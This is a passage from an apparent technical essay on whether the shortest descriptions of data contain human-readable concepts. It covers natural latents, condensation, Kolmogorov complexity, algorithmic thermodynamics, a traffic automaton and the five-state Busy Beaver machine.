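- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to determine Λ.

The temperature of the gas meets both conditions, at least approximately, as in the earlier example of air in the corners of a box. The parts can also be moments in time. The gas in a sealed box has the same total energy now and an hour from now, but its states at those two moments share little else, so the energy is roughly a natural latent between them.

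Many variables meet only one of the two conditions. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of the bicycle, because any patch shows the colour. It probably doesn't mediate between the patches, since neighbouring ones also share lighting and the edges of the frame. In the earlier gas example, Bob's latent is the exact state of one chunk. It mediates between that chunk and another, but it isn't redundant, because nobody could work it out by looking at the second chunk.

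Real cases meet these conditions only approximately, so we measure how badly each one fails. For two parts, the mediation error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the number of bits the parts still share once we know Λ. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one part, H(Λ|X₁) or H(Λ|X₂), whichever is larger.

The three 100-bit records have an exact natural latent, the 60-bit block they share.

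### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The main theorem is that if Λ mediates between the parts and Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′.

The exact case has a short proof. Because Λ′ is redundant, one function computes it from X₁ and another from X₂. Given any value of Λ, the parts are independent, so the two computed values are independent as well. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can't always be equal unless neither of them varies. So each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

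In the approximate case, the errors add up:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂)

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another thousand flips. She considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is only approximately redundant, because with a nearly fair coin the two batches might have different majorities.

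On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. A rough estimate is close to this. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is really uncertain only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The chance of that is about 6%, and the uncertainty is then about one bit, which gives an average of about 0.06 bits.

The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the first majority to within 0.058 bits. One of the two error terms is zero, because the first batch determines its own majority with certainty. Using the larger redundancy error for both terms would give a looser bound of about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

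The majority result isn't a natural latent because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. They share nearly four bits of information, and the majority result accounts for only about one bit.

A natural latent is redundant, so every other mediator determines it. It is also a mediator, so it determines every other redundant variable. This makes it the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. If two people each find a natural latent over the same parts, each latent determines the other, up to the errors in the inequality. Wentworth and Lorell call such latents isomorphic.

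In the gas example, Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's, which is the temperature, but not vice versa. Alice can still be sure that Bob's model contains her concept, even though she knows little about how his model works. The same reasoning could apply to an old scientific theory and its successor. If the old theory's concepts are natural latents over two parts of the world that it predicts correctly, any new theory that fully explains how those parts are related must determine the old concepts.

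The guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows. Treating each of 1,000 die rolls as a separate part gives a poor bound, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the rolls into two sets of 500.

### Why only natural latents guarantee a translation

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose Alice wants to be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, but knows only that his predictions agree with hers and that his latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, so X₁ must determine Alice's latent. He could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. Alice's latent must therefore be redundant, and since the setup already requires it to mediate, it must be natural.

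The proof depends on letting Bob use very wasteful latents, such as a record of every molecule in a chunk of gas. If Bob had to keep his model short, Alice might be able to guarantee a translation for latents that aren't natural. The compression claim concerns short descriptions, so the converse doesn't rule out matching parts where natural latents are missing. A defender of the claim would need a different theorem to show that parts match in those cases.

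### Two ideal learners in a bar

The theorem also has a version for particular strings and programs. In the accompanying story, a customer in a foreign bar points at someone else's drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points to a drawing on the menu to check, and the customer gets the drink they expected. Both are Solomonoff inductors, ideal learners that consider every program that could have produced their data and give shorter programs more weight. The puzzle is how they can agree on a category after one or two examples.

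Let x₁, …, xₙ be strings that each describe one drink. Suppose we split a description of all the drinks into a shared string Λ and a private string φᵢ for each drink, so that a fixed machine prints xᵢ when given Λ and φᵢ. The two conditions become:

- Mediation: Λ and all the private strings together are about as short as the shortest description of all the drinks.
- Redundancy: for each drink, Λ and φᵢ are about as short as the shortest description of that drink alone.

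Either condition is easy to meet alone. If Λ describes every drink in full and φᵢ is just the number i, then Λ mediates. If Λ is empty and φᵢ is a shortest description of drink i, then Λ is redundant. Meeting both is much harder. Under mediation, anything that two drinks share must go in Λ, since storing it in two private strings would waste space. Under redundancy, Λ cannot include anything that even one drink lacks, since it would be wasted when describing that drink. The 60-bit block meets both conditions because it is part of the 180-bit description of all three records and of a 100-bit description of each one.

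If Λ mediates to within ε bits and Λ′ is redundant to within ε′ bits, then

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

where x is all the data and O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". The proof follows the same route as before. Λ′ is part of a nearly shortest program for each xᵢ, and a computer can recover such a program from xᵢ with a few extra bits. So each xᵢ nearly determines Λ′. Given Λ, the strings have almost nothing in common, so Λ must nearly determine Λ′ as well.

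This is more informative than the fact that short programs convert whole descriptions into each other, because here a short program converts one *part* of a description into one part of another. The logarithm matters little if the drinks have rich descriptions, but it could be larger than a latent of only a few bits.

When there are several kinds of drink, the learners also have to sort them. Suppose one string is natural over drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7, another over 3 and 4, and a third over 6 and 8, while drinks in different groups share no information. Anyone looking for such a grouping will find the same one, because two drinks belong in the same group exactly when they share information. The bartender can then make a new drink of the right kind by combining that group's Λ with fresh random details.

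Real drinks share far too much for this, since beer and whisky are both liquids served in glasses. The proposed remedy is to measure every description length given the background knowledge both learners already have, so that facts common to all drinks no longer count. But this requires the learners to agree on the background first. Natural latents might organise the background too, but so far that is only a guess.

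### When natural latents exist

The customer and the bartender are assumed to have seen the same drinks, divided the scene into the same individual drinks, and counted bits on the same machine. The last assumption is fairly harmless, because using two machines only adds the length of an interpreter to the errors. A bigger problem is that most sets of strings have no natural latent.

An exact natural latent exists between two parts only if some quantity can be computed with certainty from either part, and the parts are independent once we know its value. Several of the earlier examples fail this test, including the record and its noisy copy, with 11% of the bits flipped. The strings a, b and c also have no natural latent, because no two of them share any information but the three together are not independent.

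Even a simple hierarchy can fail the mediation or redundancy condition when taken as a whole. If the first two records share another 20 bits, the 60-bit block doesn't mediate between them, and the full 80 bits aren't redundant because the third record lacks 20 of them.

A reviewer of the description-length version asked for rigorous examples in which natural latents exist, and tentatively suggested running a fairly complex program Λ on many long random strings. With high probability, Λ should then be a natural latent over the outputs. This works if Λ is "print these 60 bits, then print the input", but not for every program. If Λ flips the input's bits at positions given by a secret key, each output is another random string and reveals nothing about the key. The construction therefore also needs the condition that Λ can be recovered from each output alone.

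The same reviewer saw a similarity between natural latents and sophistication, which measures how long the model has to be in an efficient two-part description. Both separate regularities from noise, but natural latents also require the data to be divided into parts.

### Who chooses the parts

Critics of Wentworth's work objected that all his definitions depend on how someone divides a system into variables. For example, two particles might always be close together, either both near +10 on a line or both near −10. Each particle's position reveals which side the pair is on, so the side is a one-bit natural latent. But a physicist could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. If those two numbers are independent, they share no information, and the natural latent disappears.

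Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing up the world. Things act directly on their neighbours, so variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space and time make little sense. An agent's senses wouldn't normally mix them either. People can describe the inside of each patch in different ways, but this doesn't change what the patch shares with other patches.

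One critic was not fully convinced. Physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, which seems reasonable but isn't local. Many small local changes of variables can also add up to one that involves the whole system.

Locality seems a good basis for dividing up a container of gas, but it is less helpful for the data that Ruthenis wants to compress. A collection of text could be divided into letters, words, sentences or articles, and physics gives no reason to prefer any of these divisions. The choice matters because a topic such as cooking may be nearly redundant across the articles in a cookery magazine but not across their letters.

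### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, uses a different requirement to show that parts of two descriptions match, and it can handle hierarchies. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Visitors may ask several questions at once from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk has to fetch, regardless of how much is stored.

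*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The data contain four bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. If each word has its own two-bit notebook, a question about the first two words takes four bits to answer, although those words contain only three, because both notebooks include the topic. Moving the topic to a separate notebook with tags for all three words reduces this to three bits. If the topic notebook has tags for only the second and third words, the first word's notebook must store the topic again, and the same question takes four bits.

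The total information in the notebooks needed for a set of questions can't be less than the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if the total equals that entropy for every possible set of questions. The clerk can use a general notebook to decode a more specific one, so the total counts only the information each notebook adds to the more general ones.

The three records that share 60 bits, with 20 more shared by the first two, have a perfect condensation but no natural latent over all three. The 60-bit block gets all three tags, the 20-bit block gets the first two, and the rest of each record goes in its own notebook. Fetching the first and third records takes 60 + 20 + 20 + 40 = 140 bits, which is the minimum.

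The rival program that stores the first record whole and copies from it has the same total length, 160 bits. But to answer a question about the third record alone, the clerk would have to fetch the whole first record as well, reading 140 bits instead of 100. So only the other description is a good condensation, even though both are equally short.

*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives a larger example, with 36 points on a plane in four clusters that form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones can encode the full set efficiently, but answering a question about the last point alone involves all the points before it. A model with variables for the cluster centres, the group centres and the clusters' common shape does much better on most sets of questions. It isn't perfect, because a single point only roughly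 indicates where its cluster's centre is.

In a perfect condensation, each latent must be recoverable from any one of the answers it contributes to. The latents must also be independent of one another except through more general latents above them. When two perfect condensations cover the same questions, a latent together with everything above it in one determines the corresponding combination in the other, and vice versa, though the individual latents needn't match. This fits the correction terms in Ruthenis's toy shop, which also depend on the levels above them.

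Gillen and Chiang prove that any natural latent yields a condensation with at most twice the error, by giving the latent all the tags and each observation its own notebook. They also prove that a condensation yields a weaker kind of natural latent over any subset of the observations. This weaker latent can be recovered from all but one of the observations in the subset. It is an ordinary natural latent when those observations share almost nothing beyond what they all share. The agreement theorem for natural latents is therefore a special case of the one for condensation.

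Condensation still assumes that both people start with the same questions and that a good condensation exists. Demski points out that perfect condensation sometimes can't even be approximated, and a, b and c show why. No two of the strings share any information, so no notebook can usefully serve more than one of them. Three separate notebooks hold 300 bits, but the strings together contain only 200. Ruthenis's procedure has the same problem with information that appears only in combinations.

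The rules of the information desk are also somewhat artificial, as Demski admits. If visitors asked one question at a time, the most efficient arrangement would be a separate notebook for each answer, and sharing would have no benefit. The theory has to assume that several questions arrive together, and the main justification for this assumption is that it leads to good theorems.

### Weaker conditions and looser matches

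Most real latents can't be recovered from a single observation. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) therefore proposes a looser condition called almost perfect condensation. It requires that a latent be nearly determined by a large enough set of the observations it contributes to. For example, suppose there is a collection of biased dice, and each observation is the sum of rolls of two different dice. No single observation reveals much about either die's bias, but many observations together do.

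The latents of two such condensations should match one to one if, within each condensation, they contribute to sufficiently different sets of observations. If this holds for only one condensation, each of its latents should match a group of latents in the other. If it holds for neither, each latent in either condensation is still determined by a small set of latents in the other. Eisenstat describes these results informally and doesn't give full proofs.

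A random walk illustrates the loosest match. Suppose a person steps left or right at random many times, and someone summarises the path by recording the person's position about halfway through the walk, then about halfway through each half, and so on. Someone else could choose slightly different moments. The latents in the two summaries wouldn't correspond one to one, but a few positions from one summary would give a good estimate of any position in the other.

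Scenes are a harder case. The best way to recover a tree's overall shape from a picture is to look at the whole tree, including its branches. But for the tree and a branch to be separate concepts, it must be possible to recover the tree's shape without looking at that branch, which is easy only if the tree is much larger than the branch. Eisenstat sees reasons to expect that many natural examples, such as the colours at different points in a scene, have no almost perfect condensation even under a more flexible definition. If so, that would seriously limit a theory of ordinary visual concepts.

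He also notes that the looser conditions have no clear connection to compression. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* tries to establish one by relating those conditions to the retrieval cost.

The version for strings has a further difficulty, which is that a notebook can't hold less than one bit. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a long random string of binary digits, 70% of which are ones. Ideally, a top notebook would record the 70% and each digit would have its own small notebook. But an efficient code needs only about 0.88 bits per digit, so a condensation must either ignore the 70% or store digits in groups, which means reading more bits to answer a question about a single digit. A possible fix is to let the top notebook assign probabilities to the contents of the others and to use those probabilities in the score.

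Kirchner computed condensation scores for features extracted from small language models. In artificial data with known shared concepts, the best method got 86% of the way to the ideal score. In the first eight words of children's stories, it found a feature for "once upon a time there was a". But in random twelve-token windows of web text (a token is a word or piece of a word), no method differed by more than about 0.1 bits from storing each token separately. Kirchner blames this on using token positions as the parts, since the fifth token of one window has no particular connection with the fifth token of the next. So the objection about the choice of variables matters in practice too. Kirchner has not yet tested whether two good condensations of the same data agree.

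### What this gives the compression claim

If data have a natural latent Λ, at least one nearly shortest description of them has a separate part for Λ, because mediation requires Λ and the private strings together to be nearly as short as possible. Any other description that separates shared from private information in the same way has a matching part. This supports the compression claim, but only where natural latents exist.

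But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the shortest program separates the information this way. The program could be a single block of code with no private strings. We could still apply the theorem by treating the whole program as Λ and letting each φᵢ be the number i. The program would then mediate, so it would nearly determine the natural latent. But we could already obtain the latent by running the program and examining the output, and the theorem doesn't locate it anywhere in the code.

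According to Demski, the shortest program for some data might be an incomprehensible mess, though many people imagine it as a beautiful scientific theory. Condensation adds requirements because brevity alone doesn't guarantee an organised description. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and Relevance*, describes the result as a representation in which small pieces are enough to answer typical questions, and notes that people sometimes call such representations "symbolic". This kind of representation is very close to what Ruthenis wants from his world-model.

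Ruthenis could therefore search for a good condensation instead of the shortest description. His procedure already defines a variable for every subset of the data, much as condensation does. But nobody has a general algorithm for finding good condensations, and the number of possible sets of tags doubles with each additional question.

Aiming for a perfect condensation adds no length when one exists, because fetching all the answers at once also takes the minimum number of bits. Otherwise, the description may have to be longer to make each string available on its own. Giving a, b and c a notebook each does this, but takes 100 bits more than the shortest description.

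## Whether the shortest description needs higher-level concepts

Premise 3 of Ruthenis's argument is that a hierarchy that stores shared information only once is also the shortest lossless description of the world. In the comments on *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4*, a reader objected that this fails if the lowest-level laws of physics are very simple. A program containing those laws and the initial state of the universe could calculate everything that happened afterwards, including every organism, market and mind. Adding descriptions of these would only make the program longer.

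### A road with a thousand cells

A simple model of traffic shows how strong the objection is. A circular road is divided into 1,000 cells, each of which holds a car (1) or is empty (0). At every step, each car moves forward one cell if the cell in front is empty, and otherwise waits. This is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells all follow the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. A record of the road at 1,000 moments contains 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 bits.

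People who watched this road would soon start talking about jams. Cars leave a jam at the front while others join at the back, so the jam drifts backwards although no car does. The concept is useful because someone who knows where a jam is can predict, without tracking every other car, when a car will have to stop. Jams seem to be the kind of higher-level structure that the shortest description should contain if premise 3 is true.

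But a program needs only the first row and the rule. A random first row takes 1,000 bits. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours, which have 2³ = 8 possible combinations, so the rule takes 8 bits, one for each. The instructions for applying it might take a few hundred more. The program therefore describes the million bits in little more than 1,000.

No description could be much shorter, whether or not it mentions jams. The record begins with the first row, so any program that prints the record will print just that row if we add an instruction to stop after 1,000 digits. A random row, like a series of coin tosses, almost certainly can't be compressed much. A definition of "jam" would therefore take up space and save almost nothing.

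In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar point about a system's state at a single moment. If the system is deterministic, the initial state, the rule and the number of steps t are enough to specify its state after t steps. Writing down t takes about log₂ t bits, or about 20 bits for a million steps. So however complicated the later state looks, its shortest description is hardly longer than that of the initial state.

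### Ruthenis's replies

Ruthenis first suggested that higher-level structure might compress the initial state. The arrangement of galaxies reflects how matter was spread through the early universe, so whatever shortens the description of the galaxies could also shorten that of the early state. If the early state had no obvious structure, a program could describe a later, structured state and run the laws of physics backwards to recover the early one.

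He also considered the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe. A program that generated all the branches could be extremely short, and most of the bits in a full description would specify which branch we observe. He said he didn't know enough fundamental physics to be confident about this.

He then conceded that none of it helped, because the most efficient program would start from whichever moment is simplest to describe and calculate all the others from there. If one moment is simple, the rest of history could "immediately dissolve into chaos" without making the description longer. The real universe may well have had such a moment. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) describes the universe's beginning as a smooth, hot, rapidly expanding plasma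 with low entropy and low complexity, before there were any organisms or markets.

For his claim to hold, Ruthenis needed a source of randomness that acts throughout history, so that no program can calculate later states from an early one. He tentatively proposed the precision of the initial state as this source. If positions are real numbers with infinitely many digits, later digits start to affect what happens as time passes, so a program that covers a longer history must specify the initial state more precisely.

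He suggested that future structures could be a short way to specify those extra digits. For a particular tree to grow, many small details of the distant past had to be just right, so the tree might convey more bits about the past than are needed to describe it. Ruthenis called this reasoning "pretty raw" and offered the reader a $20 bounty for the objection.

### Finite precision and algorithmic thermodynamics

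Some deterministic rules look random to anyone who sees their results with limited precision. One such rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops whatever comes before the point. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so 0.1011 becomes 0.011 and then 0.11. An observer who can see only whether the number is below one half learns only its first binary digit at each step. If the starting number's digits are like coin tosses, the observations are too, and recording 1,000 of them takes about 1,000 bits. Someone who knows the starting number's first ten digits can predict the first ten observations but has to guess the rest.

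Ruthenis later cited a paper on thermodynamics in support of his reply. His summary matches *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023), which includes a reversible relative of the doubling rule called a multibaker map. Ebtekar and Hutter divide a system's possible states into small boxes, for example by rounding the position and momentum of every particle. The exact laws are deterministic and reversible, but two states in the same box can end up in different boxes, so the laws give only probabilities for which box the system will be in later.

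The theory assumes that these probabilities depend only on the present box, not on how the system got there. Multibaker maps meet this condition exactly. It is still an open problem to determine when more realistic systems meet it approximately.

If all the boxes are the same size, the entropy of a state is simply K(x), where x is the string that identifies its box. One of the paper's results covers deterministic, reversible laws. If f is the law and x contains no information about f, then, up to a constant,

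0 ≤ K(f(x)) − K(x) ≤ K(f).

A law short enough to write down therefore can't change K by much. This agrees with the reader's objection, since a simple deterministic law adds very little to the description, however much structure it produces.

The other main result covers laws that are random at the level of boxes. With probability greater than 1 − δ,

K(later state) ≥ K(earlier state) − K(t) − log₂(1/δ) − a constant,

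where t is the time between the two states. This is a version of the second law of thermodynamics, because it allows K to fall only slightly. Ebtekar and Hutter calculate that any duration up to the age of the universe takes fewer than 219 bits to state in Planck times (about 5 × 10^−44 seconds each). Even if δ is 2^−1000, the last logarithm adds only 1,000 bits. But K can rise by far more than this, because randomness keeps adding information. So Ruthenis is right that simple laws and a rounded-off initial state don't determine the rest of history.

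His reply also works only if the later digits of the initial state have no simple pattern, as one commenter pointed out. If they had one, an ideal compressor could work out the exact initial state from rounded-off data and calculate everything else from it. For example, if the number in the doubling rule starts as π − 3, the observations look like coin tosses, but a short program can print them all.

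### Whether randomness brings the concepts back

Randomness makes the shortest description longer, but higher-level concepts don't necessarily shorten it again. Suppose that after every step on the circular road, each cell has an independent chance of one in a thousand of flipping, so a car occasionally appears or vanishes. Recording whether something of probability p happened takes an average of

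h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits with an ideal code. For p = 0.001, this is about 0.0114 bits. The record contains nearly a million chances for a flip, so the noise costs about 11,400 bits. With the first row, the total is about 12,400 bits plus the rule and the instructions.

Describing the jams can't reduce this total. Anyone with the record and the rule can find every flip by comparing each row with the one before, so any complete description of the record must contain the list of flips. The flips are independent of everything else on the road, so knowing where the jams are doesn't help predict them.

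A general theorem that Ebtekar and Hutter use also supports this. If a known law gives the record x probability μ(x), an ideal code based on that law takes about log₂(1/μ(x)) bits to describe x. The chance that any program for x is more than k bits shorter than that is less than 2^−k.

The reader who raised the original objection suggested that higher-level structure could be common because it survives noise, much as a traffic jam survives one extra car. This might explain why traffic jams exist, but the shortest program could still leave out the concept of a jam.

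Ruthenis's idea about the tree has the same problem. Suppose a feature of the future takes m bits to describe and only one initial state in 2^(m+k) leads to it. Describing that feature would save k bits. But at most 2^m features have m-bit descriptions, so at most one initial state in 2^k leads to any such feature. If the laws of physics commonly produce trees, knowing that trees exist narrows down the initial digits very little. If one particular tree is a rare result, specifying it normally takes about as many bits as it saves on the initial digits.

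Higher-level concepts would shorten the description if the actual history were untypical of the law. Imagine that jams cover a tenth of the noisy road and that all 1,000 flips happen inside them. A program that defined "jam" could then list the flips in about 3,300 fewer bits, far more than the definition would take up. But if the flips were independent, the chance of this would be about 10^−1000, so it would be far more reasonable to conclude that the stated law was wrong and that jams affect the flips. Randomness could therefore support the compression claim in this way only if the history were extremely improbable or the basic laws depended on higher-level structure, and the known laws of physics contain no terms for trees or markets.

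### A universe and a dataset

No real dataset is as complete as the record of the road, which contains everything that happened there. The physicist Sean Carroll made this point in a comment on Aaronson's post. Nobody who looks at a cup of coffee learns the position and momentum of every molecule, because eyes pick up only certain large-scale features.

When a dataset leaves out most of the detail, a higher-level concept can become the shortest way to describe it. On the road without noise, the number of cars never changes. If there are 507 cars and a dataset contains only that number, repeated for each of the 1,000 moments, the Python program `print("507 "*1000)` reproduces it in 18 characters, or 144 bits. A program that stored the random first row and simulated the traffic would take more than 1,000 bits. The short program for the full record does not include the number of cars separately,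 but that number makes up most of the useful content of the program for the dataset.

Similarly, a thousand ten-bit readings from a thermometer in a litre of air contain at most 10,000 bits. Their shortest description could easily include a temperature, but not a separate entry for each of the 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. This supports Ruthenis's argument, since his compressor would work on datasets, not the complete history of the universe.

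But it doesn't guarantee that the concepts will appear. If running time doesn't matter, a program could contain only the basic laws and use them to calculate the probability of every possible set of readings, averaging over everything the molecules might be doing. It could then give the most probable readings the shortest codes. If the actual readings are typical of those laws, any other description can be shorter only by about the space needed for the laws and the details of the instruments. For a thousand thermometer readings, that extra space would probably make the program longer than one that just gives a temperature. But it could be negligible for the huge and varied dataset Ruthenis wants.

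Nobody could run such a program, and any serious limit on running time would rule it out, but K has no such limit. Ebtekar wrote in an online comment that running time "is not a consideration here" and that his second law would not hold in its current form for an entropy with a time limit. Aaronson suggests adding a limit. The program that needs only log₂ t extra bits usually takes longer to run as t grows, so under a strict enough limit, descriptions of later states would have to be much longer. A time limit seems the most useful addition to Ruthenis's argument, because people who track traffic jams instead of cars also save effort.

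### Keeping the regularities and dropping the noise

The alternative to K that a reader suggested to Ruthenis is called the algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic. It is a formal version of the model half of a two-part description. Let S be a set of strings that includes the data x, and let |S| be the number of strings in it. A program can print x by describing S and then giving the position of x in a list of its members, which takes about log₂ |S| bits. The set is a sufficient statistic if this is about as short as any description of x:

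K(S) + log₂ |S| ≈ K(x).

*Algorithmic Statistics* defines the minimal sufficient statistic as the sufficient statistic whose set has the shortest description. For most n-digit binary strings with k ones, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives this as the set of all n-digit strings with k ones. The number k is part of the model, and the string's position in a list of the set's members is noise.

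Minimising the total length does not by itself separate structure from noise. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery* (2023) points out that a set containing only the data x always achieves the minimum, and the noise is then part of the model.

For a snapshot of a gas at equilibrium, the statistic supports Ruthenis's view. The set S can contain every arrangement of molecules with the observed temperature, pressure and chemical composition, so the model is a list of quantities that physicists already use. Ebtekar and Hutter estimate that a hundred such quantities, each with a dozen digits, take only a few kilobits to write down. Nearly every arrangement in S needs about log₂ |S| further bits to specify.

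The result is different for a whole history. On the noisy road, the set can contain every record that follows the traffic rule except for the observed number of flips. Describing this set takes a few hundred bits, for the rule, the number of flips and some instructions. The remaining 12,400 bits or so identify the actual record within the set. The model contains no description of the jams. The reader warned Ruthenis about this outcome, in which the statistic would contain only the laws of physics.

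Aaronson and colleagues show that this happens very generally. For any short program that uses randomness, nearly every output has a model only slightly longer than the program. In their example of cream mixing into coffee, a person looking into the cup halfway through would describe the swirls. The minimal statistic would give the simple initial state, the mixing rule and the time since the cream went in, and would treat the shapes of the swirls as noise. The post *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) likewise argues that measures counted in bits are generally poor at capturing the complexity that simple laws gradually produce from simple beginnings.

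One way to keep the swirls is to blur the picture before measuring its K, but someone has to choose how to blur it. Aaronson and colleagues appeal to locality, as Wentworth does, and they use it to defend averaging over nearby points. They add that large features are easier to see. But if a person chooses the blur, they have already done part of the job that Ruthenis wanted the compressor to do.

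### Anthropic arguments

In *Part 4*, Ruthenis also gives three reasons to expect observers to live in a well-abstracting world. They depend on the assumption that every mathematically possible universe exists, which he treats mainly as an aid to thinking. He also says his arguments may contain errors.

If simpler histories count for more, and well-abstracting histories are simpler, a typical observer should live in a well-abstracting history. The road is a counterexample to the second assumption, because every rule in which a cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours takes eight bits to specify, whether it produces jams or chaos. One commenter agreed that the laws of the universe should be simple but saw no reason to expect the same of its initial state. Another thought that if observers should expect histories with simple higher-level structure, it would be surprising for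 the fundamental laws to be so simple too.

Ruthenis also argues that agents that forget small details have the same experiences in many slightly different universes, so they should count for more than agents that remember everything. Forgetful agents can cope only in worlds where those details rarely matter. The argument depends almost entirely on how one counts observers across universes, and one commenter rejected it because they distrust anthropic reasoning in general.

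His remaining argument relies much less on metaphysics. An agent has to fit a model of the world inside itself, so it could not survive in a world that it could not even roughly compress. Adriaans, in *The philosophy of learning*, similarly argues that any universe in which we can compute must produce data that are easy to compress. This is fairly plausible, but it supports premise 2, that the world is well-abstracting, and not premise 3. A commenter doubted that anyone has the mathematics to prove even that much, and thought that a chaotic world could contain some patterns that agents could exploit but that might hardly resemble human concepts.

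Observers might also exist without an orderly world around them. Given endless time, random motion would occasionally assemble a brain with false memories of an orderly past, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain. *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, the H theorem* (2025) argues that the usual case for taking this possibility seriously is flawed. In any case, Ruthenis's argument is about agents that survive, and a brain formed by chance would almost certainly fall apart at once.

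## Short programs that cannot be read in parts

The traffic program from the circular road leaves out the concept of a jam, but a person can still read what it contains. Many short programs are harder to understand. The long reply to *Research Agenda* divided programs into three classes: large and chaotic, small and chaotic, and not chaotic. "Chaotic" seems to mean that knowing a program's parts does little to explain its behaviour. The critic's example of a large and chaotic program is a neural network. Ruthenis expects compression to rule out neural networks because every parameter adds to the length. This would not rule out small and chaotic programs, since they are already short.

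One of the critic's examples is Van Eck's sequence, which starts with 0. If the latest number has not appeared before, the next number is 0. Otherwise, the next number is how many places back the latest number previously appeared. The sequence begins 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 2, 1, 6, 0, 5... A few lines of code can generate it, but nobody has proved that every whole number appears in it. Another example is a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short seed into a long run of digits that look random.

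If the shortest description of the world belonged to this class, a perfect compressor would output something short and complete but of little use to a reader. The critic thought that excluding such programs was the main difficulty in defining readable structure, and that Ruthenis had dismissed it. *Research Agenda* does mention "code-golfing", the use of obscure tricks to save characters, and Ruthenis expects practical tinkering to deal with it. Tinkering may be enough for tricks, but Van Eck's rule contains none. Its consequences are hard to work out even though the rule itself is easy to understand.

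### A machine with five states

A Turing machine is a very simple model of a computer. A head moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s, and a table lists what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The Busy Beaver game asks which machine with a given number of states runs longest before halting, if the tape starts with only 0s. In 1990, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock reported a five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps. Aaronson (2020), in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, conjectured that this was the maximum, and an online collaboration proved it in 2024. This is the whole machine:

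| State | If the head reads 0 | If the head reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, enter B | write 1, go left, enter C |
| B | write 1, go right, enter C | write 1, go right, enter B |
| C | write 1, go right, enter D | write 0, go left, enter E |
| D | write 1, go left, enter A | write 1, go left, enter D |
| E | halt | write 0, go left, enter A |

Each of the ten entries is either "halt" or one of 20 possible moves, so there are 21^10 tables of this size, and 44 bits are enough to specify one. Reading the entries one at a time gives almost no idea why the machine runs for so long.

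But the machine does have a readable account, which Aaronson takes from a survey by Pascal Michel. The tape encodes a whole number x, which starts at 0, and the machine repeatedly replaces it:

- If x is divisible by 3, the new number is (5x + 18)/3.
- If x leaves a remainder of 1, the new number is (5x + 22)/3.
- If x leaves a remainder of 2, the machine halts.

The numbers are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1584, 2646, 4416, 7366 and 12284, and the last one leaves a remainder of 2. Each replacement takes roughly 5x²/9 steps. Adding these up gives about 47.03 million steps, within half a percent of the true count. A person can therefore explain nearly all of the machine's running time by hand in a few minutes.

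This rule resembles the Collatz map, which halves even numbers and replaces each odd x by 3x + 1. Mathematicians still can't prove that the Collatz map always leads to 1. There is a similar gap in the account of the five-state machine, because the only known way to show that the remainders avoid 2 fourteen times in a row is to work through the numbers. If the remainders were random, the chance of this would be about one in 300.

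No entry in the table means "multiply by five thirds", so someone who studied the machine part by part would miss the most useful fact about it. But the program, which seemed opaque, turned out to have a simple explanation, and Ruthenis hopes people could make the same kind of discovery about a compressor's output. The example is still a problem for premise 3, because the table is a shorter description than the explanation. The Python loop `while x%3<2:x=(5*x+18+x%3*4)//3` takes 31 characters, or 248 bits, while the table takes 44 bits. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the lengths are in different languages, but a search for the shortest Turing machine would return the table, not the explanation.

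Aaronson also suggested that Busy Beavers should be "spaghetti code" that doesn't divide cleanly into routines. A programmer who searches for such machines came to doubt this. In a variant of the game, the four-state champion at the time ran for 32,779,478 steps, and its states had clear roles. One state chose between two others, each of which ran a simple loop, and the fourth drove the whole process. Another four-state machine ran for 158,491 steps before it settled into a repeating cycle, and the programmer couldn't tell what it was doing. Since all these machines come from searches for extreme running times, they show only that short programs can be hard to read, and provide little evidence of how often this happens.

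### Defining a chunk by what it helps to prove

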